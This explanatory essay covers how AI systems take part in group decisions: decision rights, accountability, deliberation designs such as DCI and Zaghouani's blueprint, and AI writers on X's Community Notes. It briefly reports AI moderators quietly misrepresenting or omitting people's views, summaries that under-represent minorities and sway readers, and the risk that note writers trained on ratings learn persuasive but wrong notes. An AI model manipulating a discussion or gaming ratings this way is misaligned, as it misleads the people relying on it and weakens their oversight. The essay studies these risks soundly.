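# Human and AI members in shared decision-making: roles, labels and accountability

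## What it means for an AI to take part in a group's decision

Some committees, company boards, voting systems and online communities now include AI systems in their decision-making. Some of these systems summarise what people have said, while others write proposals, score contributions or cast votes. An AI system is an *AI member* of a group when the group's rules treat its output as a contribution to the decision, and not only as material for the people who decide. A *mixed group* is a decision-making group with both human and AI members.

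A housing committee of five residents that chooses the tenant for a vacant flat could add an AI system in several ways. In the most limited role, the system drafts a summary of the applications, which the residents can use or ignore. It is then a tool and not yet a member. It has a larger role if it comments on each application and the rules oblige the chair to answer its comments before closing the discussion. It could also vote. With only the five residents voting, a 3–2 majority chooses the tenant. If the AI has a sixth vote, it can side with the two and create a 3–3 tie, so three residents can no longer choose the tenant on their own. If one resident is ill and the other four split evenly, the AI's vote decides who gets the flat.

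Three questions about this committee are easily confused: who is human, who may do what, and who answers for the result when the rejected applicant complains. The first concerns *disclosure*. A resident reading a comment may want to know whether a neighbour or a program wrote it, and disclosure means telling her. The second is a matter for the committee's rules. The committee could label every machine-written word without deciding whether the AI votes when the chair is away, or write clear voting rules and still leave the applicant with nobody to complain to.

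### Decision rights

A *decision right* is a permission to take one step in a decision. Seven of them cover most of what a group does.

| Decision right | What the holder may do | The housing AI, once it has the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propose | Put an option before the group that the group must consider | Its shortlist goes on the agenda, whether or not the chair likes it |
| Argue | Give reasons for or against an option in the discussion | It can change residents' minds, but only their votes count |
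| Rate | Score options or contributions, where the scores affect what the group sees or selects | Its scores settle which applications the residents read first |
| Vote | Cast a ballot that the rules count | It can make or break a majority |
| Ratify | Make a proposed decision binding | No offer binds the committee until it approves |
| Veto | Stop a decision that others have reached | It can block all five residents |
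| Carry out | Put the decision into effect | It sends the offer letter and releases the keys |

The order follows the course of a decision and is a poor guide to how much power the AI has. An AI that writes the only shortlist may well shape the result more than one that has one vote in six. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a framework for designing workplaces around AI, draws on a distinction between formal and real authority. If the chair always ratifies the first name on the AI's list, the chair has the formal authority to choose the tenant, but the AI's ranking determines the choice.

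Software can also acquire the authority to carry out decisions without anyone meaning to grant it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For example, a credit model may only score a loan applicant, whereas an agent may reject the applicant and record the refusal, which has different legal consequences and risks. On this account, a language model's text becomes an action only when the system calls a tool that has the authority to change something in the world. An agent's effective authority is therefore everything it may read, infer, call and do, taken together. A committee whose minutes give its AI only the right to propose, but which connects the AI to the email account that sends out offers, has also given it the authority to send them.

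Researchers are not always careful about these differences either. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of studies of human-AI teams, distinguishes three AI roles: an adviser to a person who makes the final decision, a teammate whose output the whole team shares, and a coordinator that assigns tasks. Studies of advisers support conclusions about one person's trust and decision quality, but they are weak evidence about a committee where the AI speaks to everyone at once.

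### Three roles in political deliberation

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, of the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research, uses three broader categories in the Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024): AI that supports deliberation between people, AI that participates alongside people in hybrid deliberation, and AI that replaces human deliberation.

The familiar role for AI in a group's decision is to support the discussion. The online platform pol.is and the United Nations' digital dialogues for peace both use AI agents as moderators. Such agents may quietly manipulate the discussion by misrepresenting someone's view in a summary, or by leaving out a point that people had agreed to follow up. When AI agents are participants, Fournier-Tombs worries about harmful or inappropriate ideas "polluting" the discussion. When AI "digital twins" deliberate among themselves, people lose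 a say in shaping their society and any benefit they get from talking to one another.

These roles are defined by which people are present, and they do not correspond one to one with the rights in the table. A moderator that hides comments has something close to the right to rate, although its role is classed as support. A hybrid participant might hold only the right to argue, or it might hold a veto. A deliberation among digital twins might produce only a recommendation to human voters. The roles also cover only AI that somebody invited. Fournier-Tombs points out that AI agents already take part in informal political discussion, for example on social media, sometimes without the other participants knowing.

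People disagree about how far down this list to go. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want to stop at support: AI should make it easier for citizens to take part, while the choice stays with them. They set this against liquid democracy, in which people delegate their votes. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a platform where AI agents deliberate for people, starts from the limit of that approach. However good the AI mediator, only people with time to attend can take part. The alternative is an *AI representative*, a system that argues or votes on behalf of a particular person, who is its *principal*. (A resident on a month's holiday could send one to the housing committee, where it would sit among people, so having a representative need not mean replacing the meeting.)

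### Accountability, and two ways to lose it

*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to others who can impose consequences. The housing committee might owe its explanation to an annual meeting of tenants, who can vote the five residents out. An AI member can also generate an explanation, but it is much less clear how the tenants could sanction it. They would have to turn to its *operator*, the person or organisation that runs the system and can change or stop it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable because non-human entities cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice.

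A *responsibility gap*, which may sometimes occur, is a harm for which nobody had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame. *The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) derives the idea from the ordinary principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. This principle works well enough for a conventional machine. The operator knows from the operating manual what the machine will do, and so takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine does not behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible again.

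A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement, because it changes its own rules. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own parameters by then. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but that is a different fault. He does not think society could realistically give up such machines, or that traditional ideas of responsibility could close the gap.

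Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes too much of the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. This person shields the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the crew to fly the plane. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots monitor more than they fly, and one of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback mechanisms and the crew's training among the causes, along with the crew's responses, but American news outlets emphasized the pilots' role.

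Elish focuses on the certification standard, without arguing that the pilots flew well. Under that standard, an autopilot functions correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so any failure in the handover counts as the pilot's. The housing committee could make its chair responsible for any failure in the same way, by having the chair sign forty AI-ranked refusals at the end of a long evening.

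### The boundary argument

The *boundary argument* is that people and AI systems collaborate better when a group keeps identity, decision rights and accountability distinct and visible. It consists of four claims, which are worth separating because any of them could be false while the others are true. Experiments provide evidence about some of them, and a theorem limits how cleanly a group can divide responsibility.

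People can judge how much weight to give a contribution if they know what it came from. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) explains that people interpret a human colleague's mistakes in light of the colleague's reputation, role and accountability to others. AI systems have none of these, so their unexpected failures are harder to interpret and to recover from. A committee may know from years of experience that its treasurer is careful with figures but unreliable on building regulations, but it has no such experience with the AI. People can also misjudge how many others hold an opinion. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns of a "majority illusion", in which a small group uses realistic bots to make its own opinion look like the common one.

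US government guidance supports the claim that others should be able to hold a person to account. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Item GOVERN 3.2 of its *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for organisations to have policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities" for overseeing AI systems and for what the framework calls human-AI configurations. NIST's companion Playbook explains that AI systems in these configurations are "explicitly designated and treated as team members in primarily human teams", which is close to a mixed group. Its reading list for the item includes Elish's article.

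GOVERN 3.2 is narrower than it may sound, though. Much of the Playbook's advice on it separates people from other people, in particular those who use a system from those who oversee it. Nor does the framework fix where the line between people and AI should run. An appendix by NIST lists AI systems that decide autonomously, systems that defer to a human expert and systems that a human decision-maker uses as an additional opinion, and asks only that the human roles be clear. (NIST is currently revising this first version of the framework.)

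If the housing committee put its choices to all the tenants and let any tenant enter AI agents as voters, a tenant with twenty agents would have twenty-one votes. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which deals with AI agents on blockchains, reports that copying an agent's capabilities costs almost nothing and that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct entities. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) reviews a possible remedy for human voters, "proof of personhood" protocols, which aim at one person, one vote by making it hard for anyone to obtain a second identifier. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues for a related tool, a digital credential from a government or another trusted body that lets users show an online service they are human while keeping their privacy. The claim here is that one person cannot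 multiply their votes through machines if the group knows which voters are people and counts each of them once. Labels alone would not prevent this, since twenty honestly labelled agents could still cast twenty votes.

The last claim is that clear roles keep members from doing the same job twice, or leaving it undone because each thought another had it. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) describes a science team in which several people might need to check one analysis by an AI agent, but the shared code and analyses rarely made clear who had to verify what, or why. A team can keep a written record of what each member can do, which is easy to inspect but goes out of date. If members learn this by working together instead, their knowledge stays accurate, but newcomers can't see it. On the housing committee, two residents might phone the same referee while nobody checks an applicant's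 income because everyone assumed the AI had done it.

### The case against fixed boundaries

Critics of fixed boundaries have two complaints, and they do not sit together very comfortably. If people keep every binding step for themselves, they may waste what the AI does better. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that organisations rarely have to accept or reject an AI recommendation whole. They can treat delegation as a weight, α, between 0 and 1:

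*executed decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation*

The reference comes from an independently validated process. Suppose the AI recommends a rent reduction of £60, the committee's usual formula gives £40, and α, the weight given to the AI's figure, is 0.25. The tenant then gets a reduction of £45. The committee can adjust α as circumstances change, whereas a fixed rule would have ignored one of the two figures. Combining figures this way suits rents and budgets better than it suits the flat, which cannot be divided between families. *From Automation to Augmentation* also cites work showing that a manager may deliberately refuse to delegate to a more accurate AI because staff would then have less reason to invest in their own judgement.

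The other complaint is that the formal boundary does not hold in practice. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, objects to categories such as "human-in-the-loop" because they stay the same even when authority shifts. For example, a diagnostic system begins by flagging anomalies and gradually comes to make preliminary diagnoses. The doctor still has the formal right to decide, but now relies on a process that nobody can readily inspect. Engin also cites evidence that nominal human oversight often fails to produce meaningful accountability. She proposes replacing the categories with continuous scales for decision authority, process autonomy and accountability, with thresholds at which the rules should change. She concedes that the framework has not yet been validated over time in real deployments.

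It can even be hard to classify a participant as human or AI. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* describes hybrid accounts, whose owners sometimes post themselves and sometimes leave an agent to post for them. A fixed label on such an account may be wrong some of the time.

In 2004, Matthias noted a difficulty with human checks in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the program was meant for places without an expert, and if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. The housing committee has a milder version of this problem. If the residents brought in the AI because they had no time to read forty applications, then under a rule that they must check every ranking, they would either have to read all forty anyway or sign something they have not read.

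## Deliberation systems with written roles for agents and people

Several designers have tried to specify in advance what AI systems and people may each do in a discussion. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI), a set of rules for a council of only AI systems. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), AI systems draft a group's statement and people approve it. *The Council Magna Carta* (Proteus, 2026) is a short charter for seven AI agents and one human.

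### A council with no human members

In DCI, four copies of one language model discuss a problem and settle on an answer. Prakash calls them delegates, although they do not represent anybody. The copies differ only in their instructions. The Framer works out what the question is, the Explorer suggests unusual options, the Challenger looks for weak assumptions and risks, and the Integrator combines the others' ideas. These roles are tendencies rather than exclusive rights, so the Challenger may still make a proposal.

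Every contribution must be one of fourteen types, such as *propose*, *challenge*, *ground* (tie a point to evidence) or *update* (revise one's own position). The software rejects any contribution that does not fit the format and prompts the delegate again. The record therefore shows which statements were objections and to what, which is hard to reconstruct from an ordinary group chat.

The delegates begin by submitting their views privately, so that the first speaker does not set the direction for everyone. The procedure merges similar ideas into at most five options. The delegates then criticise and revise these, and score up to three finalists. A shared workspace keeps a list of open disagreements. New options can enter before a cutoff round, but only if they are materially different, plausibly better and linked to evidence.

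For each criterion, the procedure multiplies a delegate's score by the delegate's confidence, the strength of its evidence and its relevance to the criterion:

*total = sum over criteria of [weight × sum over delegates of (score × confidence × evidence × relevance)]*

If one delegate scores an option 8 with a confidence of 0.5 and another scores it 6 with a confidence of 1, they contribute 4 and 6 points, all else being equal. The second delegate adds more to the total, despite its lower score, because its confidence is higher. Since delegates report their own confidence, one that overstates it gains influence.

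The discussion can stop when one option leads by a set margin, when it has enough support, or when no fatal objection remains. If none of this happens within two rounds, the procedure picks the option that wins the most pairwise comparisons. If that does not settle it, two further rules apply, and as a last resort the Integrator chooses between the top two options, in effect holding a casting vote. In the experiments, 51% of sessions needed these fallback rules. Prakash gives a simple proof that every session ends, based on the limits on rounds and options and on the last rule always producing one winner. The proof does not show that the winner is a good option.

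Each session produces a "decision packet" with the chosen option, the unresolved objections, a minority report, the next steps and the conditions for reopening the decision. In one example, the delegates had to design software that could process 100,000 events a second and that four engineers could build in three months. The Explorer proposed a ledger that nobody could alter. The Challenger objected that such a small team would struggle to build one in time. The council chose a simpler design, recorded the ledger proposal in the minority report, and listed a tenfold rise in traffic as one condition for reopening the decision.

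Prakash does not assign any step in DCI to a person, so it is not a mixed group. A person could set the weights of the criteria, submit an option along with the delegates, take over the Integrator's casting vote, or treat the packet as a proposal that needs ratification, but the experiments do not cover any of these roles. Prakash describes DCI's process as accountable in the sense that it leaves an audit trail. A person could use the trail to explain a decision, but the design does not assign anyone that duty.

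### What the structure bought

Prakash tested DCI on 45 tasks in seven areas. Five were routine decisions, included as a check because deliberation should not help with them. The delegates were copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a newer Google model graded the answers from 1 to 10 without being told which system had written them. Prakash compared DCI with the same model working alone, four copies debating freely, four copies answering independently with a model picking the best answer ("voting"), and one copy generating several lines of reasoning from which the best answer was selected ("self-consistency"). In the table, a token is a word or piece of a word that the model processes.

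| System | All 45 tasks | Hidden-profile tasks (5) | Routine tasks (5) | Mean tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | 8.84 | 9.25 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Voting | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| Self-consistency | 8.65 | 9.08 | 8.96 | 21,249 |
| DCI | 8.24 | 9.56 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
| Free debate | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.58 | 9,458 |

DCI scored 0.95 points higher than free debate on the 40 non-routine tasks (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.54). But the single model beat DCI overall while using about 1/62 of the tokens. The exception was hidden-profile tasks, which require combining pieces of information that no single viewpoint contains. DCI beat the single model by 0.31 points on these, but there were only five of them. On routine questions DCI came last by a wide margin, and in the session logs, delegates invented disagreements about questions with clear answers.

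It also isn't clear that the written roles were what helped. Prakash removed three parts of the system in turn, on 25 tasks each, and the average score was 8.61 without the four roles, 8.32 without the typed contributions and 8.33 without the closing procedure. All three were slightly above the full system's 8.24, but none of the differences was statistically significant. DCI therefore provides little support for the boundary argument's claim that clear roles help members work together, at least among copies of one model.

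DCI wrote a minority report in 98% of sessions, and none of the other systems wrote any. That figure alone may not mean much, because DCI's last step always calls for such a report, so it mainly measures whether the software followed its format. The single model listed more risks per task than DCI (10.5 against 4.3) and more objections (7.3 against 3.8). These counts don't measure how good the points were. Still, someone who wanted to know what could go wrong would have got a longer list from the single model, which was much cheaper.

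Language models gave all the grades. Prakash had AI judges from three companies assess 20 of the answers, and each ranked DCI above free debate, so the comparison does not depend on a single judge. People might not agree with these rankings. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared human and AI ratings of summaries of public opinion and found only a limited correlation between off-the-shelf AI judges and people.

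### From one person's comment to a ratified statement

Zaghouani's blueprint responds to the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts a group statement from people's opinions and revises it in light of their criticism. In evaluations with over 5,700 participants, more than 56% preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Critics replied that people might endorse a statement without being able to trace or contest how it represents them. Zaghouani therefore adds a way to trace and contest this, and leaves the final decision to people.

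The paper's worked example is a discussion of urban transport with 200 participants. One of them comments that the city should require wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Software sorts all the comments by meaning into five groups. Her comment goes into a group written by twelve people who care about disability access. At this stage the system maps the opinions but does not look for a consensus.

A language model then drafts several possible statements. Each has to represent the main groups, include at least one minority criticism and name a conflict of values that remains unresolved. The system chooses the draft with the highest value of

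*α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure*

Coverage measures how closely the draft matches each group's comments. Diversity does the same for minority groups, with more weight for those that seem important or distinctive. Erasure is a penalty for leaving out important criticisms. Setting the four weights is a political choice, since a high α favours a popular statement even if it omits an awkward point. Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on limits for the weights before the discussion starts.

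The next step is a provenance check, which links each clause of the draft to the comments behind it. Similar wording does not prove that a comment influenced a clause, so the software also removes the comment, generates the clause again and looks for a change. This "knockout" test measures influence, not accuracy, so a clause could depend heavily on a comment and still misstate it. The blueprint suggests flagging a group as under-represented if its coverage score is below 0.7. In the example, the disability group scores 0.52.

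The participant sees that the draft mentions "inclusive design" but not accessible vehicles, and challenges the clause. Participants normally get three challenges per round, and members of under-represented groups get more. One suggested formula is 3 + 2 × (1 − p), where p is the group's share of representation. If that means its share of the participants, 12 out of 200, she gets 4.88 challenges. The system offers her three alternative wordings. She picks one, and the software rescores the revised statement and logs the change. A facilitator can review these steps but does not have to.

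A random selection of participants reviews the statement, which is revised to take account of their feedback. The whole group then votes on whether to ratify it, subject to a minimum turnout. Facilitators can veto any output if they record a reason. Participants can force the group to reconsider if enough of them object, for example 20% of those active. With all 200 active, that is 40 people, so the disability group would need 28 other participants to object. Its members are protected mainly by the earlier right to challenge, which works only if one of them notices the problem.

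This design has not been tested. The transport discussion and its scores are illustrative. The paper states that it has no implementation results, and where a table describes the design's robustness as "Tested", it refers to tests that the blueprint requires. The Habermas Machine's results are evidence that people often like AI drafts, but not that provenance checks or challenges work. Zaghouani proposes an experiment that would compare the full design with human facilitation, AI mediation alone, a version without the provenance display, and a version without the right to challenge. With 150 people in each of the five conditions, it would cost an estimated $11,000 to $15,000.

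### A charter for seven agents and one human

The *Magna Carta* is much less elaborate. According to its subtitle, seven AI agents and one human wrote it for themselves. Two members, Proteus and Thales, ratified it on 4 March 2026.

Its first article gives each member a distinct identity and each agent a "voice" that others must not misrepresent. An agent can reply through a "lightweight session", without its full context, but the reply must carry a mark that everyone can see. The mark distinguishes two states of the same agent, whereas disclosure usually distinguishes an AI from a person. An agent can make a commitment, such as agreeing to do some work, only from a full session. Any member may speak, disagree or stay silent. Proteus has the final say on direction, priorities and what the council builds, while the others advise, debate and propose.

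The rule on commitments is sensible. A housing committee could also use it, since an AI that has not loaded the applications should not be able to promise anyone a flat. But the charter gives Proteus the final decision without identifying which member is the human, so Proteus could be either that person or an AI in charge of them. The charter also has no procedure for overruling Proteus and names no one who would answer to outsiders for what the council does.

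The charter is an example of what such a group might write down, but there is no independent evidence about how it works in practice. The council's own website, latentwinds' *The Council Window*, is a self-described "curated, read-only view" that publishes selected excerpts. Readers cannot tell from these excerpts how often agents broke the rules or whether the marks made any difference to the other members.

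### Tools and epistemic agents

A more basic objection is that language models should not have a voice of their own on contested political questions, however carefully the rules define that voice. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) distinguishes between using a model as a tool and treating it as an *epistemic agent*. A tool supports people's reasoning while they decide what counts as a good reason. An epistemic agent is a participant whose contributions carry weight as reasoning in their own right. The same program is a tool if the housing committee treats its comment as material to check, and an epistemic agent if the committee treats the comment as one more member's considered opinion.

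Flechtner had groups of five AI agents discuss twelve topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated, including climate policy and bioethics. The groups used eleven configurations of models, two of which mixed models from different companies. Before and after two rounds of discussion, each agent rated statements about the topic and ranked possible policies. In 660 of the 1,980 runs, the agents answered this survey twice with no discussion in between, leaving 1,320 deliberations.

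The agents were good at the manners of debate. An automated measure of qualities such as respect and justification gave them 2.94 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. They did worse on the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which measures whether a group's policy preferences fit its views on the underlying considerations. For every pair of participants, researchers correlate the two sets of ratings and, separately, the two policy rankings. Then

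*DRI = 1 − 2 × average absolute difference between the two correlations*

If two people's ratings correlate at 0.8 and their rankings at 0.5, the difference is 0.3 and the DRI is 0.4. If both correlations are −0.5, the DRI is 1, because the two people disagree about policies to the same extent as about the reasons for them. A group therefore does not score higher simply by reaching agreement.

Human assemblies raised their score on the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) by about 0.099 on average. AI groups with detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained about 0.029, with a confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.076. These AI groups did best on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and their scores fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden.

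Members of the AI groups also started closer to agreement, with an average distance between their survey answers of about 6.5, compared with 18.8 for people. During discussion, members of the human groups moved closer together by 1.21, whereas members of the AI groups moved slightly apart, by 0.26 to 0.37. I find the gap in starting positions more informative than the difference in direction.

 Groups that start so close together have little room to converge.

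A pilot of 60 deliberations tried to correct this by giving the agents personas built from real participants' answers. The starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the DRI did not improve. Telling copies of a model to hold different views may therefore not be enough to make them reason like a group of people with different views. This fits the DCI result, where removing the four roles did no measurable harm.

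The evidence has limits, most of which Flechtner acknowledges. The models date from late 2025 and had no special training for deliberation. The study did not test groups that mix people and AI, so it does not directly measure how one AI member affects a committee of five residents. *Procedural Parity, Outcome Mismatch* (Flechtner, 2026) is the benchmark study behind the figures, and *Can LLMs deliberate?* reports the same 1,980 runs, so the three works do not independently confirm one another. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) adds a separate comparison with a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll. It also found that AI agents can display the visible features of deliberation without matching the population they simulate or changing their positions in response to one another.

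Flechtner would still let AI systems summarise information, translate, organise meetings, prompt people to reflect on their own views and help moderators handle breaches of procedure. The warning sign is that people try to argue with the system or persuade it, because they are then treating it as an epistemic agent. On this view, AI systems should not stand in for absent people, which they do on Habermolt.

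### Ratifying what an AI has summarised

Zaghouani's blueprint allows the AI to summarise and leaves the decision to people. This does not by itself meet the objection, because people cannot judge reasons they never see. Suppose the 200 participants in the transport discussion received only the final statement. Someone from another group who read "inclusive design" would not know that twelve people had asked for accessible vehicles. If she voted yes, she would also be approving the AI's choice to leave that detail out, without knowing it had done so.

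Such omissions are likely. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 4,500 people each gave an opinion on a question and then rated an AI summary of opinions on it. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. Summaries can also change the views of the people who are supposed to check them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants who saw an AI summary of a debated issue held attitudes and supported policies closer to the summary's position than people who saw no summary.

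Telling people that an AI wrote the summary may not help much. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) were already sceptical of AI summaries and said they preferred user reviews. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as such, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. Choosing between sources in that setting is quite different from ratifying a policy, but the result casts some doubt on any design that relies on a label to keep reviewers alert.

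Influence is not always harmful. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared the effect of discussing policies with language models to the results of four large American deliberative polls, and found that the models tended to shift people's views in the same direction as deliberation with other people had. This is somewhat reassuring about the direction of the average shift, but it does not help the twelve people whose point is missing from the statement.

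DemocracyNext's *Deliberative Muscles & AI* draws a slightly different line from Flechtner, between AI that gives people ready-made conclusions and AI that prompts them to work out their own. A summary can fall on either side, depending on whether people can check it against the original comments. The blueprint's provenance links and challenges allow this, so it does better than a bare vote on an AI-written text. A person who ratified a DCI decision packet would be worse off, because the minority report is also AI-written and the packet contains no human comments to compare it with.

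Reviewers could also read some of the original comments. If each participant in the transport discussion wrote one comment, a reviewer who read 20 of the 200 at random would have about a 73% chance of seeing at least one from the disability group. Reading 40 would raise the chance to about 94%. The size of the consultation makes little difference. With 50,000 comments and the same 6% minority, a sample of 20 would still have about a 71% chance of including one of the minority's comments. For a 1% minority, the chance is only about 18%, so the group would depend on members of that minority to notice that their point had disappeared.

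## Community Notes: AI systems write, people rate

The social network X uses Community Notes to add context to misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes with a source, other volunteers rate them, and a note appears under the post if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. X started the system in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and has shown notes directly under posts since November 2022. Since September 2025, AI systems have been writing notes too. X's announcement, quoted in The Week (2025), described this as "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." AI systems may propose notes, but only people may rate them.

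### One note, from request to display

Before an AI system can write a note correcting a post, such as one that presents a four-year-old photograph of a flooded airport as this morning's news, someone has to register as the system's operator. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the rules as of June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which also makes the Grok language models. The operator must accept X's developer terms and give the AI writer an X account with a verified email address and phone number. That account must not already be a Community Notes contributor, so human and AI notes come from separate accounts.

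The writer then takes an automatic admission test on its 50 most recent notes, which has three checks. At least 95% of the notes must have working source links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment or abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a model trained on past human ratings, to predict whether people will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the writer's notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that people had found helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. Of the 65 accounts that began the test, only five failed the ClaimOpinion check, 13 never submitted 50 notes, 15 passed but published nothing, and 32 passed and published.

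Readers who doubt the airport photograph can press a button to request a note, or ask Grok under the post whether it is true. X sorts posts into four feeds by the strength of these signals. The largest feed includes about 24,000 posts a day, and a post needs only one indirect signal to appear there. The smallest has about 430 a day and requires several explicit requests. New AI writers see only the smallest feed and must build a record of helpful notes to get the others.

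The AI writer finds the original photograph in a news archive and submits a note. In its quickstart guide for developers, X requires a text of up to 280 characters with a source link, and a statement of whether the post is misleading. X also tells developers in the guide to submit everything in a test mode that the public cannot see. That instruction must be out of date, since Miller and colleagues count thousands of AI notes on public display. X's overview of the service gives a limit of 250 submission requests a day, whereas Miller and colleagues give a maximum of 500 notes.

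Raters see a purple text label on the rating form and the note's detail page showing that a program wrote the note. They mark it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can add tags such as "incorrect information". A note generally needs at least ten ratings to earn helpful status and at least five to be declared unhelpful. If the airport note earns helpful status, everyone who sees the post sees the note. After 24 hours, X also notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to the post, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts that receive a Community Note* (2026).

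An AI writer's ratings also determine how much it may write in future, through its hit rate:

*hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) ÷ (helpful + not helpful + undecided)*

An AI writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the percentage of its notes rated helpful minus the percentage rated unhelpful. A writer with 18 helpful notes, 3 unhelpful ones and 79 undecided has a hit rate of 15% and can submit up to 200 notes a day. At 20% the limit is 500. If people reject eight of the writer's last ten decided notes, the limit falls to two. These rules are much stricter than the admission test. Among human notes with enough ratings to count, 10.4% end up helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day. X does not apply this quota to human writers.

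### How the score separates agreement from popularity

A simple majority would let the larger political camp publish whatever it liked. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the model that X uses instead:

*predicted rating = overall mean + rater effect + note effect + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)*

The rater effect measures how generously someone rates notes in general. The last term measures how much people with a certain viewpoint tend to like certain notes. The model infers each person's viewpoint from past ratings, without data on their politics, and the resulting scale matches left and right quite closely. The note effect is the part of a note's ratings that generosity and viewpoint can't explain, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

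A simplified example leaves out the rater effects and gives the two camps viewpoints of +1 and −1.

| | First camp (90 raters) | Second camp (10 raters) | Raw mean | Midpoint between camps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note A | 100% helpful | 10% helpful | 91% | 55% |
| Note B | 80% helpful | 80% helpful | 80% | 80% |

For Note A, the overall mean and the note effect must add up to a number that gives 1.00 when the note's viewpoint is added and 0.10 when it is subtracted. That number is 0.55, and the viewpoint is 0.45. For Note B, the mean and the note effect add up to 0.80, and the viewpoint is 0. Subtracting an overall mean of 0.5 gives Note A a score of 0.05 and Note B a score of 0.30. Note B therefore ranks higher, although a larger share of all raters liked Note A.

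The real model also includes a penalty, called regularisation, that pulls every score towards zero. A note with many ratings has enough evidence to resist the pull, and a note with few does not. In a simple version, a note whose ratings run 0.4 above what the other terms predict gets a score of

*0.4 × n ÷ (n + λ)*

where n is the number of ratings and λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 5, the score is 0.20 after five ratings and 0.36 after fifty. This guards against publishing a note on the word of a few enthusiasts. It also puts notes that arrive late at a disadvantage, because they collect fewer ratings.

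### Why people kept the ratings

Li and colleagues, several of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed that human and AI notes should compete in one pool and that only people should rate them. They argue that trust in Community Notes comes from who rates the notes, so the notes can stay trusted even if AI writes some of them. Language models can search and summarise quickly, but people are better at handling breaking news and niche subjects, and at guessing how others will read a post.

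The ratings can also improve the AI writers. Li and colleagues call this *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. A model learns to predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft, and from that estimates the draft's score. Training then rewards the AI writer for drafts with high predicted scores.

They list four risks. The most serious is that an AI trained to win ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. Human volunteers may lose interest if AI writes most of the notes. Notes may converge on one bland, inoffensive style. AI writers may also produce more notes than volunteers can rate.

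### A year of AI notes

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of X's public data by the think tank R Street Institute, counted 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. Between September and March, AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of those that reached helpful status. By June 2026, a single system, SpaceXAI's own Community Writer, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of helpful ones, according to Miller and colleagues. Helpful notes per day, from people and AI together, rose 86% in the year after AI writers joined.

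Human writers showed no clear sign of giving up. They wrote roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month throughout the period R Street studied. In June 2026, 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal, and 42% had no human one. Miller and colleagues take the 42% to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another, but some of those posts may never have attracted a human writer anyway.

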